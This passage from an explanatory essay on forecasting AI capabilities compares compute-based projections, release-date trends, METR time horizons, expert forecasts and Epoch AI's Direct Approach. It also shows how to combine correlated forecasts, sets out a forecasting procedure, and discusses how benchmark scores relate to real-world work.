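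All this adds to the error in a forecast for a specific date. Compute that grows 5 times a year increases by 3 orders of magnitude in 4.3 years, but at 3.6 times a year it increases by only 2.4. On a benchmark where scores rise 10 points per order of magnitude, a forecast that assumed the faster rate would then be 6 points too high, even if the curve from compute to score were perfect.

### Trends by release date

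The simplest alternative to a compute projection is to plot scores against release dates. The release date is a proxy for compute, data and algorithms, which have all improved over time.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods, each starting from either training compute or release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly with a sigmoid. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with a sigmoid. The measure is either PC-1, the first of the principal components that Ruan and colleagues used, or Elo, a rating from a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

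They back-tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group to predict the second group's scores, then to the first two to predict the third's, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, in points, for frontier models, which are those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
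|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the two best results, but this advantage holds only for frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models with a single sigmoid, the error was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using release date. Developers release small models alongside large ones, so the date alone is weak evidence about a model that is not near the frontier.

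The back-test also used short test windows, some only two months long, and few models counted as frontier models. The 8.2-point error is therefore an estimate for forecasts months ahead, not years.

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. The record in early 2026 was 80.9%, about 6 points lower. They had expected their forecast to be too low, if anything, because their method ignored reasoning models. But they had also assumed that a perfect score was possible, and OpenAI later found serious faults in at least 16% of the tasks.

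The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, used scores from only eight models and was much less certain. The best guess was that agents would match the expert baseline around December 2026, but the 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

The main objection to date trends is that they don't account for a change in one of the causes. Suppose compute has been growing by a factor of 5 a year and better recipes have been reducing the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 15 a year. If compute growth drops to a factor of 2.5 a year, effective compute will grow by 2.6 orders of magnitude over the next three years, compared with the 3.5 implied by a date trend. A forecaster who tracks compute can correct for this as soon as the slowdown is visible.

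### METR's time horizons

Both methods need a benchmark that future models won't saturate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that we can't forecast how models several years from now will score on tests hard enough for them, because those tests don't exist yet.

METR tried to solve this with a scale that has no maximum. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve that can be written as

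chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time people need for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but estimates of the rate have changed. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled about every seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of 11 at the first rate and 64 at the second.

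Part of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the test tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6, more than one extra doubling, although the models were the same.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks hardly got harder for AI models between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model family improved at a constant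 rate, its horizon would grow quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range, and a line fitted there would predict later horizons that are too long.

By early 2026 the best models were also close to the top of the task set. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities still followed an exponential trend.

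Critics mostly object to the tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR itself had listed several ways the tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, the model doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks penalize a mistake. A time horizon is therefore still a benchmark result, even though it is measured in hours.

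### Expert forecasts

Experts can consider things that no curve includes, such as an unreleased training method or a likely shortage of chips, but so far they have tended to underestimate benchmark progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 in case the trend had become steeper. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had been estimated at 12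 hours.

The evidence against the forecast was weaker than it looked. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the previous leader. The old trend implied a horizon of about six and a half hours by then, which is within METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra noted how noisy the estimate was but revised the forecast anyway.

Cotra's method also shows the main weakness of using expert panels as separate evidence. Cotra started from the METR trend and adjusted it. If most panelists do the same, averaging their forecasts will cancel out their individual adjustments but not an error in the shared trend. Combining the panel's median with that trend would then count much of the same evidence twice.

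### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, projects loss instead of benchmark scores. It then estimates how much scientific text a judge would have to read to tell whether a model or a person wrote it. If the judge can't tell after reading a whole paper, Epoch AI assumes the model can do the work that went into writing one.

The reducible loss, L − E, provides the link. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, L − E is the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. Roughly, then,

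tokens needed ≈ 2.2 / (L − E)

An ideal judge would need about 41 tokens to identify a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP using Hoffmann's printed constants, or about 80 using the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

Human judges need more text than ideal judges to tell a model's writing from a person's, and Epoch AI had to guess how much more. The table shows the training compute a model needs to pass as human over a 10,000-token paper.

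| Text a human judge needs, compared with an ideal judge | Hoffmann, as printed | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1 × 10³⁷ FLOP | 1 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 100 times as much | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The estimate changes by about six orders of magnitude depending on the guess about human judges, and by two or three depending on the scaling law. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit, because AI could transform science without imitating scientists perfectly, but the assumption that convincing text implies competence is hard to test. The approach also doesn't predict scores on particular benchmarks, so forecasters can't use it to correct their predictions of those scores.

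### Combining two forecasts

Suppose a compute projection gives a score of 70% with a standard error of 12 points, and a date trend gives 80% with a standard error of 8. These errors are close to those that Pimpale and colleagues found for their direct compute curve and their best date method. The usual way to combine them is to weight each forecast by its precision, which is one divided by its squared error:

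combined score = (70/12² + 80/8²) / (1/12² + 1/8²) = 77%

The compute projection gets 31% of the weight and the date trend 69%. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is

1 / √(1/12² + 1/8²) = 6.7 points

which is better than either forecast alone. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Both forecasts use scores from many of the same models. A faulty answer key or a new harness would affect both, and once the forecaster has converted compute into a date, both also assume that past growth continues.

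With a correlation of 0.6 between the errors, the same weights give a standard error of

√((0.31 × 12)² + (0.69 × 8)² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.31 × 0.69 × 12 × 8) = 8.3 points

This is no better than the date trend alone. The break-even correlation is about 0.48. A forecaster who knew that the correlation was 0.6 could choose better weights, 7% for the compute projection and 93% for the date trend. The error would still be 8.0, so the compute projection would add almost nothing.

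The correlation of 0.6 is only an example. A forecaster could estimate the real one by back-testing both methods on the same held-out models and checking how often their errors had the same sign. The estimate would be rough, though, because there are only a handful of frontier models.

The weights also depend on standard errors that may be wrong. If the target is several years away, a standard error of 8 points is probably too small for the date trend, because the test windows were so short. Doubling it to 16 gives the compute projection 64% of the weight and lowers the combined forecast to 74%. The combined forecast's standard error becomes 9.6 points if the errors are independent.

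### A procedure

The 12-point error above could come from the following steps, for a model with ten times the compute of today's largest.

1. State the conditions, including the date and the version of the questions. There is strong evidence for this step, since the choice of harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points.

2. Take the error from back-tests at the same distance. Epoch AI's sigmoid missed by an average of 6 points one order of magnitude ahead. If the errors follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a standard error of about 7.5. Very large misses were more common than a bell curve implies, so the example uses 9. This step rests on evidence up to about three orders of magnitude, where the available back-tests stop. Beyond that, the forecaster has to guess how the error grows.

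3. Average over several curves. Suppose four curves that fit equally well predict 64%, 68%, 72% and 76%. Their average is 70% and their spread is about 4.5 points. The disagreement between curves is a measured fact, but giving them equal weight is a judgement.

4. Widen the range for changes of recipe. If better recipes save a factor of 3 in compute each year, they add about 0.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute over the 17 months before the target model arrives. That is worth about 7 points if scores rise 10 points per order of magnitude. A curve through many developers' models already includes some of this gain, so the example leaves the forecast at 70% and adds 6.5 points of error. The past gains are evidence, but the size of the allowance is a judgement. A developer who plans to keep the same recipe can leave it out.

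5. Shift weight to other evidence as the distance grows. There is little evidence, though, that date trends or expert panels hold up better over many years, so the new weights are a judgement. Over five orders of magnitude, the honest result may be a range so wide that the exact weights hardly matter.

Steps 2 to 4 give √(9² + 4.5² + 6.5²), or about 12 points. This may be slightly too wide, because a back-test already includes some of the error from choosing the wrong curve.

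### From a score to useful work

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would not show what a model can do outside the test. When METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it said that capabilities were clearly increasing very rapidly in some sense, but that it was unclear how this corresponded to real-world impact. By late 2026 several organisations had measured performance on real work, with mixed results.

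OpenAI's internal data support the view that higher benchmark scores bring real gains. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, which means the task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

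Success also varied widely by type of work, in ways an average score would hide. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated what models can do. Naam calculated the length of real task at which models succeed 80% of the time. After an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, it was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

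Some of that gap arises because METR's figures reflect how long a generally skilled programmer needs, while a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only three- to fourfold. Naam also found that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend. Success on long tasks still rose quickly, which is possible because a model can start to succeed at harder tasks without becoming reliable on easier ones.

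Models seem particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks where a program can check the answer, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Scores may therefore rise faster than performance on work that is hard to check.

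Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. None of them, including the two at the top of its Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. This is good evidence that a leading score doesn't guarantee useful work, but it is weak evidence about progress, because models could have come much closer to the standard during the year and still failed.

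### How far to rely on compute

The best argument for compute trends is that compute causes better performance and developers control it. A company deciding whether to pay for a tenfold larger run needs to know how much the extra compute will improve performance, which it can't learn from a date trend. Forecasts for a single training recipe have also been accurate over three to four orders of magnitude of compute, at least in the cases that developers chose to publish. Large data centers take about two years to build, so outsiders can partly anticipate the next increase in compute.

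The case against extrapolating from compute is strongest for outsiders who want to forecast the best score at a future date. They don't know the training compute of most current frontier models, and the compute curves of Pimpale and colleagues did worse than the best date trends. Recent progress at Anthropic gives another reason for doubt. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI and, according to The Indian Express, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

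Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

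If METR is right, a curve fitted to Anthropic's compute and index values before October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the rise since then. A date trend fitted to the same period would have missed by just as much. Because the two methods would have agreed, a forecaster who treated them as independent would have been more confident in a forecast that was much too low.
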